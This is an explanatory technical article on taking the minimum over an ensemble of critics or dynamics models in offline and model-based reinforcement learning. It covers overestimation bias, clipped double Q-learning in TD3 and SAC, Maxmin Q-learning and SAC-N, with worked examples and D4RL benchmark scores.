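# Minimum-over-ensemble pessimism in offline and model-based reinforcement learning

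## Learned values, learned models and the rule of the most pessimistic member

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. A program, called the agent, observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action, and receives a numerical reward and the next state. It must learn which actions bring the most reward in the long run. Minimum-over-ensemble pessimism is one way of dealing with what the agent does not know. The designer trains several networks to estimate what an action is worth, or to predict what it will lead to, and scores the action by the least favourable result. An action therefore scores well only if every network's result is favourable.

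### Values, actors and critics

In a simulated running task, the state consists of the robot's joint angles and speeds, an action sets the torques of its motors, and the reward at each step is its forward speed minus a penalty for effort. A policy, written π, is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for every state. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, states the agent's goal as choosing the policy that maximises the sum of expected rewards. Most methods also discount future rewards by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37 per cent of the same reward now, and a reward of 1 at every step for ever has a discounted sum of 100.

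The Q-function gives the expected discounted total after taking action a in state s and following π from then on:

Q(s, a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Everything after the first reward is again a discounted total, one step later. This gives the Bellman equation, which ties the value of one state and action to the value of the next, and from it comes the target that most of these methods train towards. In the notation of Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, the target is

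y = r + γQ(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next state and a′ the action that the policy picks there. Training moves the network's output for (s, a) towards y.

The target contains the network's own estimate. This is bootstrapping, which *A Unifying Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2020) describes as plugging in a learned value to improve the estimate of the state before it. Bootstrapping lets the agent learn from the first step of a run before the run ends, but it also carries errors backwards. Suppose the step earned a reward of 1 and the next state and action are truly worth 50. The correct target is 1 + 0.99 × 50 = 50.5. If the network estimates the next value at 60, the target is 60.4, and 9.9 of the 10 points of error pass into the earlier estimate. Ten steps further back, about 9 points remain.

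With five possible actions, an agent can compute Q for each and take the action with the largest value. It cannot do this for motor torques, which vary continuously, so actor-critic methods train a critic network, which estimates Q for the current policy, and an actor network, which is the policy itself. Training alternates between updating the critic towards the Bellman target and updating the actor to favour actions with higher estimated Q. Updating the actor this way also favours actions whose Q is overestimated, so learned values tend to end up above the true ones.

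### Learning from a fixed dataset

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns a policy from a fixed dataset of transitions (s, a, r, s′) instead of gathering its own experience by interacting with the environment, as it does in online reinforcement learning. Another policy, called the behaviour policy, produced the data, and it might be an older controller, a human driver or a hospital's doctors. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give medicine as a case where offline learning may be the only option, since nobody would let a partly trained policy treat patients.

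The difficulty comes from the action a′ in the Bellman target. The states in the target come from the dataset, but the actor chooses a′, and the dataset may not contain that action in that state. The critic has to extrapolate the value of such an out-of-distribution action. Some extrapolated values will be far too high, and since training pushes the actor towards high values, the actor will learn to choose those actions. An online agent would then take the action, receive less reward than predicted and lower its estimate. An offline agent cannot try the action, so the inflated value stays, enters the targets of earlier states, and grows over further rounds of training.

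Levine and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which Kumar and others trained a standard actor-critic method offline on HalfCheetah, a two-legged running simulation. The return of the learned policy first rose and then fell sharply during training. A larger dataset did not generally prevent the decline, which suggests that the cause was not overfitting to a small sample. The same kind of method can do very well without any correction when the behaviour policy chose its actions uniformly at random, because no action is then out of distribution. Coverage, meaning how well the data represent the states and actions that the new policy would visit, therefore matters more than the size of the dataset.

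A second mismatch appears at deployment, when a small mistake leads the agent into a state missing from the dataset, where further mistakes become likely. For an imitator that learns from perfect action labels and errs with probability ε on the recorded states, the best general bound on mistakes over H steps grows as H²ε. If the imitator can gather labels in the states it reaches, the bound grows only as Hε. For 1,000 steps and an error rate of one in 10,000, these worst-case terms are 100 and 0.1. The difference shows how much a learner can lose when it cannot collect data in the states its own actions lead to.

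Levine and colleagues sort the remedies that suit bootstrapped methods into two groups. Policy constraints keep the actor close to the behaviour policy. Uncertainty methods leave the actor unconstrained but lower an action's value according to how poorly the data support it. A common uncertainty method uses a lower confidence bound, which is the average estimate minus a multiple of its uncertainty. Another takes the minimum over an ensemble. Both are pessimistic because they deliberately value an uncertain action below the best estimate of its worth.

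### Dynamics models, rollouts and ensembles

A critic estimates future reward as a single number, while a dynamics model takes a state and an action and predicts the next state, and often the reward. Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) note in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* that designers usually train the model to predict the change in state, which keeps successive predictions close together. To generate a sequence of imagined steps, called a rollout, the actor proposes an action from a recorded state, the model predicts the outcome, and the process repeats from the predicted state. The agent can then train on the rollout as if it were recorded data.

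A learned model can save a lot of data. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) used one to plan online and needed about an eighth as much data on the half-cheetah task as a leading model-free method (one without a dynamics model). In offline learning, though, the model's predictions can't be tested in the environment. A policy optimised against the model can therefore do well in the model but badly in the environment, and there is no exploration to correct the model. He (2023) calls this problem model exploitation in *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Rollouts add to the risk because they can reach unfamiliar states as well as unfamiliar actions.

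Pessimism therefore requires a measure of how far to trust a prediction, which can be uncertain in two easily confused ways. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of data, while aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the environment. A robot that steps on loose gravel slides a little differently each time, and more data will give a better estimate of how much the slides vary without making them vary less. If the robot has no data on ice, its predictions there have epistemic uncertainty, which collecting that data would reduce.

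Chua and colleagues handle the two kinds of uncertainty separately. To capture randomness in the outcome, each of their networks outputs a probability distribution with a mean and a variance. That variance can take arbitrary values on inputs far from the training data, so it is not a reliable sign that data is missing there. For epistemic uncertainty, they train an ensemble, with five networks in their experiments, and look at how much the members disagree. If two members predict a next speed of 2.0 and 2.1, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, the outcome is noisy but the members broadly agree. Predictions of 1.0 and 3.0, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, suggest missing training data.

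In their ensemble, each member learns from its own resampled copy of the dataset, which statisticians call a bootstrap (unrelated to the bootstrapping of values above). According to Levine and colleagues, earlier work with deep networks found little benefit in resampling. Different random starting weights are enough to make members disagree where data are scarce. Most ensembles in this literature use this simpler method, and their disagreement is a practical sign of uncertainty, not a guaranteed measure of it.

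The distinction between risk and ignorance also applies to critics. Q is an average over outcomes, so a gamble with well-known odds has one correct Q-value, and critics with ample data should agree on it even if the outcomes vary widely. Disagreement among critics therefore reflects ignorance of the correct value, and pessimism based on it is not risk aversion.

### The benchmark behind most of the numbers

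Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020), in *D4RL*, released a set of offline datasets with simulators for testing the resulting policies, and papers from 2026 such as *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* (2026) still report results on it. The score is

100 × (return − random return) / (expert return − random return)

so 0 matches a random policy and 100 an expert. Nothing stops a policy from exceeding 100.

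Two task families recur, locomotion and AntMaze. In the locomotion tasks (Hopper, HalfCheetah, Walker2d), a simulated body must move forward, with a reward at every step. The "random" data come from an untrained policy. The "medium" data are a million steps from an agent whose training stopped early. "Medium-replay" contains everything that agent recorded while training to the medium level, and "medium-expert" mixes medium and expert data in equal parts. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot must reach a goal in a maze, and the reward is 1 on arrival and 0 otherwise. The score is the percentage of successful attempts, which *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures over 100 episodes. The agent often has to stitch together a route from A to C using recordings that run from A to B and from B to C. A planner chose the waypoints for those recordings,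 and *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) notes that this makes the coverage narrow.

Small differences in these scores deserve little weight. Jackson and colleagues found that many researchers tune their settings by running candidate policies in the simulator, to differing and often unreported extents, so published scores partly measure the tuning. Fu and colleagues concede that their D4RL tasks do not cover environmental randomness in depth, so success on them is mainly evidence about handling missing data.

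### The minimum as a unanimity requirement

Let Q₁, …, Q_N be the members of an ensemble of critics. The minimum rule values an action at minᵢ Qᵢ(s, a), the lowest estimate that any member gives it. For any threshold c,

minᵢ Qᵢ(s, a) ≥ c exactly when Qᵢ(s, a) ≥ c for every member i.

An action's lowest estimate reaches a threshold c exactly when every member's estimate does. A single estimate below c is therefore enough to keep the action's score below c, and in that sense each member has a veto at every threshold. Adding a member while leaving the others unchanged can lower an action's score or leave it the same, but never raise it. The median of an odd number of estimates corresponds to majority voting, since it reaches c exactly when most of the estimates do.

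Suppose three critics give these estimates, with the highest entry in bold in each of the last three columns:

| Action | Critic 1 | Critic 2 | Critic 3 | Mean | Mean minus half a standard deviation | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, common in the data | 50 | 52 | 51 | 51 | 50.6 | **50** |
| B, rare in the data | 64 | 58 | 46 | 56 | **52.3** | 46 |
| C, absent from the data | 95 | 70 | 15 | **60** | 43.3 | 15 |

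The mean selects C, largely because of one estimate of 95, while the minimum selects A. At a threshold of 48, all three actions pass with a majority of critics, but only A passes with all of them. A mild lower confidence bound selects B, so pessimism comes in degrees, and the minimum is fairly pessimistic in this example.

The right choice depends on the true values, which the table does not contain. If C is really worth 20, taking the minimum has saved the agent from a bad mistake. If C is worth 70 and A is worth 51, the agent loses 19 points by following the rule, and because it learns offline, no later experience will reveal the loss.

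### Where the comparison with unanimity stops

The minimum rule always selects an action, whereas a committee that requires unanimity can fail to agree and leave the status quo in place. The agent ranks the actions by their minima and takes the highest. It does not apply the threshold c, which served only to state the equivalence. Subtracting 100 from every estimate in the table would make all three minima negative, but the agent would still take A.

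"Paralysis" is therefore a misleading word for what usually goes wrong, which is that the agent keeps to familiar actions. A pessimistic runner that learned from medium data goes on running at roughly the speed in its records and passes over a faster gait that those records barely contain. Standing still would also be an unfamiliar action for it. Pessimism leads to inaction only where doing nothing is itself familiar, as it might be in hospital records full of cases where the doctors chose to wait.

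Familiar actions are not necessarily safe, either. If the dataset covers a reckless manoeuvre thoroughly, the critics' estimates of its value will be similar, and taking the minimum will barely lower the estimate. Whether the agent avoids the manoeuvre then depends on whether the rewards in the data reflect the danger.

Agreement among ensemble members is also weaker evidence than agreement among people who reached their views separately, because the members usually share a dataset and an architecture. Fujimoto and colleagues acknowledge that even their pair of critics is "not entirely independent". Taking the minimum does not remove an error that all members share.

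## The minimum of two critics: clipped double Q-learning

Fujimoto and colleagues introduced the minimum rule to deep reinforcement learning in 2018, originally to correct a statistical bias in online learning. They had found that older corrections for the same bias did little in actor-critic methods.

### How zero-mean errors produce overestimation

Q-learning works with a finite list of actions and has no separate actor. Its target uses the largest estimate at the next state:

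y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′), with the maximum over all actions a′

Suppose each estimate is the true value Q(s′, a′) plus an error e(a′) that averages zero, and let a* be the action that is truly best. Whatever the errors turn out to be, the largest estimate is at least as large as the estimate for a*. Therefore

E[max (Q(s′, a′) + e(a′))] ≥ E[Q(s′, a*) + e(a*)] = max Q(s′, a′).

Suppose two actions are both worth 50, and each estimate is independently 10 too high or 10 too low with equal probability. The larger estimate is 60 unless both errors are negative, which happens one time in four. Its average is therefore 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 40 = 55. The maximum is 5 points too high on average, even though each estimate is unbiased.

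The excess grows with the number of actions. If m actions are equally good and their errors are spread evenly between −ε and ε, the excess averages ε(m − 1)/(m + 1), which is a third of ε for two actions and 0.82ε for ten. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) traces this result to Thrun and Schwartz (1993) and adds a lower bound that doesn't require the errors to be random or independent. If the errors across equally good actions sum to zero but have a mean square of C, the largest estimate exceeds the true value by at least √(C/(m − 1)). With ten actions and a root-mean-square error of 3, that is at least 1. This bound holds whether the errors come from noisy rewards, scarce data or a network that is too flexible or not flexible enough.

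Bootstrapping then compounds the excess. Suppose both actions in the example give a reward of 0.5 at every step and lead back to the same state, so that with γ = 0.99 each has a true value of 50. If fresh errors add an average excess of 5 at every update, the average target is 0.5 + 0.99(Q + 5), and the estimate rises until it reaches 545, which is 495 too high.

Overestimating every action's value equally would do no harm, because the ranking of actions would stay the same. In practice the excess differs between states and actions, so bootstrapping spreads wrong information about which states are better. Van Hasselt and colleagues distinguish this from deliberate optimism, in which a designer adds a bonus to uncertain actions so that the agent will try them. Overestimation appears after the agent has updated on an action, when its value seems certain. They measured overestimation in DQN,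 a deep-network version of Q-learning, on six Atari games with six random seeds each. The estimates consistently ended above the returns the agent later received. In the two games with the most extreme overestimation, the agent's score fell when the overestimation began.

### Separating selection from evaluation

Q-learning uses the same numbers to pick the next action and to value it, so a lucky error counts twice. Double Q-learning, which van Hasselt proposed in 2010, trains two Q-functions and assigns each new experience at random to one of them. When Q₁ is due for an update, it selects the action and Q₂ supplies the value:

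y₁ = r + γ Q₂(s′, a₁), where a₁ is the action with the largest Q₁(s′, a′)

If the two sets of errors are independent, an error that makes Q₁ select an action does not affect Q₂'s estimate of that action. In the example above, the average falls from 55 to the correct 50.

When the actions differ in value, the average double Q-learning target falls below the true maximum because Q₁ sometimes selects the worse action. Suppose one action is worth 50 and the other 46, with the same coin-toss errors. Q₁ selects the worse action one time in four, so the average target is 0.75 × 50 + 0.25 × 46 = 49.

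Double DQN applies part of this idea to deep networks without training a second network. DQN already keeps a target network, a copy of the Q-network that it updates only periodically to keep the targets stable. In Double DQN, the current network selects the action and the target network estimates its value. However, the target network shares much of the current network's error. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, trained Double DQN on 57 Atari games with five seeds each, and it overestimated in every game except Montezuma's Revenge. Their method, which trains two Q-functions on each other's estimates, overestimated less than Double DQN in 42 of the games.

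### Why an actor needs a stronger correction

The bias is less obvious in an actor that improves by small gradient steps, because it never computes a maximum. Fujimoto and colleagues compare two small updates of the same actor to prove that the bias still arises. One update follows the gradient of the learned critic, and the other follows that of the true Q-function. The learned critic values the first update at least as highly as the second, since the first follows that critic's gradient. The first is at most as good as the second under the true Q-function. So if the learned critic does not undervalue the second update on average, it must overvalue the first, which is the one the agent makes.

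The actor-critic version of Double DQN uses the current actor to choose the next action and the target critic to estimate its value. Because the actor changes slowly, the current critic and its delayed copy, the target critic, stay too similar to give independent estimates. Fujimoto and colleagues found that this version overestimated values about as much as the uncorrected method.

They next tried full double Q-learning with two actors and two critics, each critic valuing the action of the other critic's actor. This reduced the bias without removing it, because the two critics still share some of their errors. In some states Q₂ is even higher than Q₁ for the action that the first actor chose, although Q₁ is already likely to be too high there. The remedy was to cap Q₂ at Q₁, which amounts to taking the lower of the two:

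y = r + γ min(Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′))

This is clipped double Q-learning. For given estimates, its target can never exceed the ordinary target that uses Q₁ alone. In the example with two equal actions, the target uses 60 only if both critics give the selected action 60. Q₁ does so three times in four, and Q₂ does so in half of those cases. The average is therefore 47.5, which is 2.5 too low, whereas the average with Q₁ alone was 5 too high.

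Fujimoto and colleagues briefly mention a second effect of taking the minimum. The more the two estimates vary, the lower their minimum tends to be, so the target favours states whose values the critics estimate consistently. Later offline methods use the minimum mainly for this effect.

### One update of TD3

The full algorithm, TD3 (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient), has one actor, two critics and a slowly updated target copy of each. One step runs as follows with the settings of the 2018 experiments.

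1. The agent takes the actor's action plus a little random noise (standard deviation 0.1) and stores the transition (s, a, r, s′) in a memory called the replay buffer.
2. It draws 100 stored transitions at random.
3. For each one, the target actor proposes an action at s′. The algorithm adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, cut off at ±0.5, so that a narrow spike in a critic's estimates has less influence.
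4. Both target critics value this action, and the lower value goes into the target. If the reward is 1 and the values are 62 and 55, then y = 1 + 0.99 × 55 = 55.45. If the episode ended in failure at s′, y is the reward alone.
5. Both critics train towards the same y. If their current outputs for (s, a) are 58 and 54, the first moves down and the second moves up.
6. At every second step, the actor moves in the direction that raises Q₁, and each target network moves 0.5 per cent of the way towards its current version. The delay gives the critics time to reduce their errors before the actor responds to them.

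TD3 takes the minimum of the two critics when it computes targets, but it updates the actor using Q₁ alone. Suppose Q₁ and Q₂ give action X estimates of 70 and 40, and action Y estimates of 55 and 54. The update favours X because its Q₁ estimate is higher. The estimate of 40 lowers the targets for earlier states, which makes the agent less likely to reach this state, but it does not directly steer the actor away from X.

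Soft actor-critic (SAC) does use the minimum for that purpose. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, designed it to maximise reward together with the randomness of the policy, which encourages the agent to explore. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) gives the quantity that the actor minimises as

E[α log π(a|s) − min(Q₁(s, a), Q₂(s, a))]

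where α sets the weight on randomness. Apart from the randomness term, the actor prefers Y in the example, since its lower estimate is 54 and X's is 40. SAC's critics use the minimum in their targets as well. According to *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018), SAC could learn even a simulated humanoid with 21 action dimensions using a single Q-function, but a second one sped up training considerably, especially on harder tasks. An offline method built on SAC thus applies the minimum twice, once in the values it learns and once in the actions it favours.

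### What the 2018 experiments measured

Fujimoto and colleagues measured the bias on Hopper and Walker2d over a million steps of online training. They compared the critic's average estimate over 10,000 states with the average discounted return of 1,000 episodes run with the current policy from states in the replay buffer. DDPG, the single-critic method that TD3 builds on, clearly overestimated values on both tasks, and the clipped target removed most of the overestimation.

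They also removed and added components one at a time. The table gives average returns (raw rewards, not D4RL scores) over the last ten evaluations of ten trials, each a million steps long.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 9,533 | 3,305 | 4,565 | 4,185 |
| TD3 without the clipped target | 9,793 | 1,837 | 2,579 | 850 |
| TD3 with a Double DQN target instead | 10,307 | 2,156 | 3,117 | 1,092 |
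| TD3 with a double Q-learning target instead | 9,434 | 1,774 | 3,100 | 2,446 |
| Retuned DDPG | 8,401 | 1,062 | 2,362 | 564 |
| Retuned DDPG plus the clipped target | 6,470 | 1,134 | 3,979 | 3,819 |

On Ant, a four-legged walker, the clipped target raised TD3's return almost fivefold. On Hopper and Walker2d it raised the return by nearly 80 per cent. The clipped target did not help on HalfCheetah, where TD3 did slightly better without the minimum, and adding the minimum alone to retuned DDPG lowered the return by 23 per cent. The small differences on HalfCheetah mean little, since TD3's best returns there varied between trials with a standard deviation of about 860. The gains on the other three tasks are too large to attribute to such variation, but on Hopper the clipped target helped only in combination with TD3's other changes.

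In their published comparison with SAC, Fujimoto and colleagues tested an early version that did not use their clipped target. They note that the later version, which does, was competitive with TD3 on most tasks.

### Is underestimation "far preferable"?

Fujimoto and colleagues accept that taking the minimum can push estimates too low, but they call this "far preferable" to overestimation because the policy update does not propagate the values of underestimated actions. Suppose an action is worth 50. If its estimate is 70, the actor moves towards it, and the inflated value enters the targets of earlier states. If its estimate is 30 and another action is correctly estimated at 45, the actor moves to the other action. The agent loses 5 points, but the estimate of 30 does not enter those targets.

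This reasoning covers only the actions the actor rejects. The target also applies the minimum to the action the actor picks, and bootstrapping passes the low value back to earlier states. In the earlier example of two equal actions that give a reward of 0.5 at every step, the clipped target's average shortfall of 2.5 lowers their estimated value from 50 to −197.5. The example is extreme because it draws large new errors at every update, and the agent loses no reward because both estimates fall together. As with overestimation, the damage depends on how uneven the error is.

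The asymmetry that Fujimoto and colleagues point out between overestimation and underestimation can work against the agent when the best action is underestimated. An online agent soon corrects an overestimate by trying the action. But the actor moves away from an underestimated action, so the agent may not collect the data that would correct the estimate. Offline, neither error gets corrected because the agent can't collect new data.

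Nagarajan and colleagues found some evidence that less overestimation is not always better. When their two Q-functions had separate networks, which often led to underestimation, the median-like average score over the 57 games was 23 per cent higher than Double DQN's. With partly shared networks, which overestimated more, it was 32 per cent higher. On a subset of 11 games, also training the separate networks on separate data reduced overestimation further and lowered the scores substantially. Part of that drop may be due to each network having less data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the bias.

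### Low estimates that sustain themselves

Ren, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning*, raise a more fundamental objection, that a low estimate can cause the mistakes that keep it low. They show this first for double Q-learning, in a task with two states. In state s₀, action a₀ gives a reward of 1.1 and stays in s₀, while action a₁ gives a reward of 1 and leads to s₁, where every later reward is also 1. With γ = 0.99, s₁ has a value of 100, and the best policy stays in s₀ for a return of 110. Each update adds an independent error between −1 and 1 to every estimate.

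Suppose the current estimate for s₀ is 100.162. The target for a₀ is then 1.1 + 0.99 × 100.162 = 100.26, and the target for a₁ is 100. Because errors can be as large as 1 point, a lead of 0.26 means the agent picks a₀ only 62.2 per cent of the time. The average value of its picks is 0.622 × 100.26 + 0.378 × 100 = 100.162, so the update leaves the estimate unchanged.

Ren and colleagues call such a value an approximate fixed point, and this task has three of them, at 100.162, 101.159 and the correct 110. The average update moves an estimate just above 101.159 up towards 110, and one just below it back down to 100.162. At 110, a₀ leads by 10 points, which is too much for the errors to overturn. The estimate of 100.162 is far below what the agent could earn, but it is accurate for an agent that picks a₀ 62.2 per cent of the time, so comparing it with the returns of that policy would show no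 bias.

These low fixed points slow learning but don't necessarily stop it. Ren and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of double Q-learning on this task, with normally distributed errors. After 200,000 updates, nearly a third of the runs had not found the best policy, while the others had escaped through lucky errors. All the runs started at 100, next to the low fixed points, because a run that starts elsewhere may never get trapped. The simulation therefore shows that trapping can last a long time, but gives little evidence of how common it is.

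Ren and colleagues give a separate example for clipped double Q-learning, on a slightly different task. It too has three fixed points, at 100.491, 101.833 and 101.919. The agent picks a₀ 83.1 per cent of the time at the lowest and practically always at the other two. This is firm evidence that clipped double Q-learning has extra fixed points, but they did not run the corresponding simulation for it, so evidence on how long an agent would stay near them is missing.

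This seems to conflict with a proof by Fujimoto and colleagues that clipped double Q-learning converges to the optimal values. The proof applies to a table with a separate entry for every state and action, each updated infinitely often with shrinking step sizes. Both critics' entries for an action move towards the same target, so the gap between them closes and taking the minimum eventually stops lowering the estimate. Ren and colleagues instead assume that new errors of the same size arise in every round, as they might when a network never fits its targets exactly. Deep networks are closer to this assumption, although their errors are hardly independent from one round to the next.

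The proposed remedy sets a lower bound on the target. The algorithm builds a simplified, tabular model of the task from the stored experience and computes values in it by dynamic programming (working backwards through the table). It then trains towards the higher of the usual target and the tabular value. The table excludes actions that are not in the data, which keeps the bound from being too optimistic. In the two-state task, a lower bound of 100.5 for s₀ was enough to get the agent unstuck, even though it is far below 110.

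On Atari games, with five runs each, the floor improved both Double DQN and a clipped variant of it. Without the floor, the clipped variant hardly improved on Double DQN, but when both used the floor, it did better in most games. The combination depends on the quality of the table, because a floor that is too high would bring back overestimation. Ren and colleagues offer no general guarantee against this.

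### How the number of estimators changes the sign of the bias

If one estimator gives values that are too high and the minimum of two can give values that are too low, the number of estimators can serve as a control. Lan, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Maxmin Q-learning*, use the target

y = r + γ max min Qᵢ(s′, a′), with the minimum over i = 1, …, N and then the maximum over a′

Here the minimum applies to every action before the agent selects one, whereas clipped double Q-learning takes it only for an action already selected. For M equally good actions with independent errors spread evenly between −τ and τ, Lan and colleagues prove that the average bias is

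γτ(1 − 2t), where t = [1/(1 + 1/N)] × [2/(2 + 1/N)] × … × [M/(M + 1/N)].

The formula gives the following biases, in multiples of γτ:

| Estimators N | 2 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.33 | +0.78 |
| 2 | −0.07 | +0.40 |
| 3 | −0.29 | +0.13 |
| 4 | −0.42 | −0.06 |
| 8 | −0.67 | −0.44 |

With two actions, taking the minimum of two estimators already makes the bias slightly negative, whereas with eight actions the bias becomes negative only at four estimators. No single number of estimators N is right for every task, and the formula does not carry over directly to TD3 or SAC, because their actors search a continuous range of actions and their critics make related errors.

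Lan and colleagues tested which sign of bias is better in a task with two states. From state A, going right ends the episode with a reward of 0. Going left leads to state B, where each of eight actions ends the episode with a reward of μ plus zero-mean noise between −1 and 1. Overestimation favors going left, because the agent values B at the largest of its eight noisy estimates. When μ was positive, making left the right choice, ordinary Q-learning found the best policy fastest and double Q-learning settled on a worse one. When μ was negative, every method found the best policy. Double Q-learning was fastest, followed by the Maxmin versions with more estimators. The results are averages over 5,000 runs.

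These results contradict the claim that underestimation is preferable in general. Overestimation helped when the noisy part of the task was better than the alternative, because it drew the agent there, and it delayed learning when the noisy part was worse. But this agent was learning online, and the case for underestimation is stronger offline. Even offline, an agent that underestimates will miss B when B is the better choice.

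A deep-network version of Maxmin Q-learning matched or beat the alternatives on seven small games, with 20 runs each and N tuned between 2 and 9. In two of the games, Pixelcopter and Asterix, a larger N slowed early learning but led to a better final score.

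## Many critics in offline learning, and how strong the minimum is

Lan and colleagues varied the number of estimators to correct a bias in online learning. In offline learning, the same number sets how heavily the minimum penalises actions that the dataset does not cover. Early offline methods used the minimum of two critics only to supplement other safeguards, such as a constraint that keeps the actor close to the behaviour policy. *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (An, Moon and colleagues, 2021) tested how much the minimum could do alone by dropping the other safeguards and raising the number of critics from two to N.

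Their method, SAC-N, is soft actor-critic with a larger ensemble. All N critics train towards one shared target:

y = r + γ[min Qⱼ(s′, a′) − α log π(a′|s′)], with the minimum over j = 1, …, N

The actor proposes a′, and α again sets the weight on randomness. The actor itself learns to maximise

min Qⱼ(s, a) − α log π(a|s).

With N = 2, SAC-N is ordinary SAC. SAC-N needs no estimate of the behaviour policy, and it can still choose an unfamiliar action if all N critics value it highly. An and colleagues consider this an advantage over methods that lower the value of every unfamiliar action, because a network's extrapolation is sometimes right.

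### How far the minimum falls below the mean

Suppose the critics' estimates of an action are independent draws from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ. Their expected minimum is then m − c_N σ, where the multiplier c_N depends only on the number of critics. An and colleagues use a standard approximation:

c_N ≈ Φ⁻¹((N − π/8) / (N − π/4 + 1))

Here π is the number 3.14…, not the policy, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. For ten critics the fraction is 9.607/10.215 = 0.9405, which gives 1.56, compared with an exact value of 1.54. For 2, 50 and 500 critics the exact values are 0.56, 2.25 and 3.04.

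The minimum therefore behaves on average like a lower confidence bound, with N setting how many standard deviations to subtract. Adding critics is an inefficient way to raise this multiplier. Going from 2 to 10 critics raises it by almost 1, but going from 50 to 500 raises it by only 0.79, and a multiplier of 4 would take about 19,000 critics.

With hundreds of critics, the result also depends heavily on the assumption that the estimates are normally distributed. If they were uniformly distributed instead, none could lie more than 1.73 standard deviations below the mean. The multiplier for two critics would hardly change (0.58 instead of 0.56), but for 500 critics it would be 1.73 instead of 3.04. The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because the critics share a dataset and a target.

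### When the minimum changes the choice

For example, a familiar action might have estimates with mean 10 and standard deviation 0.5, and an unfamiliar one might have estimates with mean 12 and standard deviation 2. The table gives the expected minimum for each, with the higher one in bold.

| Critics N | c_N | Familiar action | Unfamiliar action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 9.72 | **10.87** |
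| 6 | 1.27 | 9.37 | **9.47** |
| 7 | 1.35 | **9.32** | 9.30 |
| 10 | 1.54 | **9.23** | 8.92 |
| 50 | 2.25 | **8.88** | 7.50 |
| 500 | 3.04 | **8.48** | 5.93 |

The unfamiliar action's mean is 2 points higher and its spread is 1.5 points larger, so its minimum, averaged over many possible ensembles, falls below the other action's when c_N exceeds 2/1.5 = 1.33. This first happens with seven critics. With that many, the unfamiliar action's minimum has a standard deviation of about 1.25 across ensembles, so a single ensemble is almost equally likely to favor either action.

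The seventh critic leaves the agent 4 points better off if the unfamiliar action is really worth 6, and 2 points worse off if it is really worth 12. The formula does not include these true values. N determines how much disagreement among the critics lowers the value estimate, but whether disagreement tends to accompany overestimation depends on the task and the data.

### How the penalty adds up

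Since the target contains the minimum, bootstrapping carries the penalty backwards. Suppose σ is the same for every state and action. One update lowers a target by γc_Nσ, and the next update passes this reduction on and adds another. The total reduction D settles where D = γ(D + c_Nσ), which gives

D = γc_Nσ / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99 and σ = 1, taking the minimum over ten critics lowers the value estimate by D ≈ 152. A policy that earns a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 100, so its estimate would be about −52. D would be about 56 with two critics and about 301 with 500.

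A uniform reduction in value, like uniform overestimation, doesn't change which action the agent chooses. Behaviour changes only when the spread differs between courses of action. The reduction for an action is c_N times the discounted sum of the spreads on the steps that follow it. Suppose a familiar route has a spread of 0.05 at every step, which with ten critics lowers its value by 7.6. A shortcut has a spread of 2 for ten steps and then rejoins familiar ground, which lowers its value by 36. The agent will take the shortcut only if its average estimated value is more than 28 points higher than the familiar route's.

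In practice, the spread does vary in this way. All the critics fit the same targets on recorded transitions, which pulls their estimates together. Unrecorded actions have no targets, so the estimates there depend on each network's starting weights and how it extrapolates. Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2022) observed in *Q-Ensemble for Offline RL* that, during training, the standard deviation levels off for dataset actions but keeps growing for a very long time for random ones. The strength of the penalty therefore depends on the length of training as well as on N.

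### SAC-N on the D4RL datasets

An and colleagues first checked that the minimum penalises the right actions. They trained ten critics on halfcheetah-medium and measured the gap between the ensemble's mean and its minimum, both for actions from the behaviour policy and for uniformly random actions. The gap was much larger for random actions throughout training, and it closely tracked the standard deviation, as expected from the formula. Adding critics widened the difference between the two kinds of action. Random actions are an easy test because most of them lie far from the data. The actor is trained to choose actions with high estimates, and these may lie just outside the data, where the critics can still give similar wrong values.

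They then trained SAC-N on 18 locomotion datasets, with four random seeds each, and compared it mainly with CQL (conservative Q-learning), a leading offline method at the time. CQL adds a training term that lowers the values of actions the policy is likely to take and raises those of recorded actions. It uses no disagreement signal. The table shows some of the D4RL scores. The "full-replay" data contain everything an agent recorded while training to expert level.

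| Dataset | SAC (two critics) | CQL | SAC-N | Critics in SAC-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| halfcheetah-medium | 55.2 | 46.9 | 67.5 | 10 |
| halfcheetah-full-replay | 86.8 | 76.9 | 84.5 | 10 |
| hopper-medium | 0.8 | 61.9 | 100.3 | 500 |
| hopper-medium-replay | 7.4 | 86.3 | 101.8 | 200 |
| walker2d-medium | −0.3 | 79.5 | 87.9 | 20 |
| walker2d-expert | 0.7 | 109.3 | 107.4 | 100 |
| Average of all 18 | 16.2 | 73.7 | 84.5 | |

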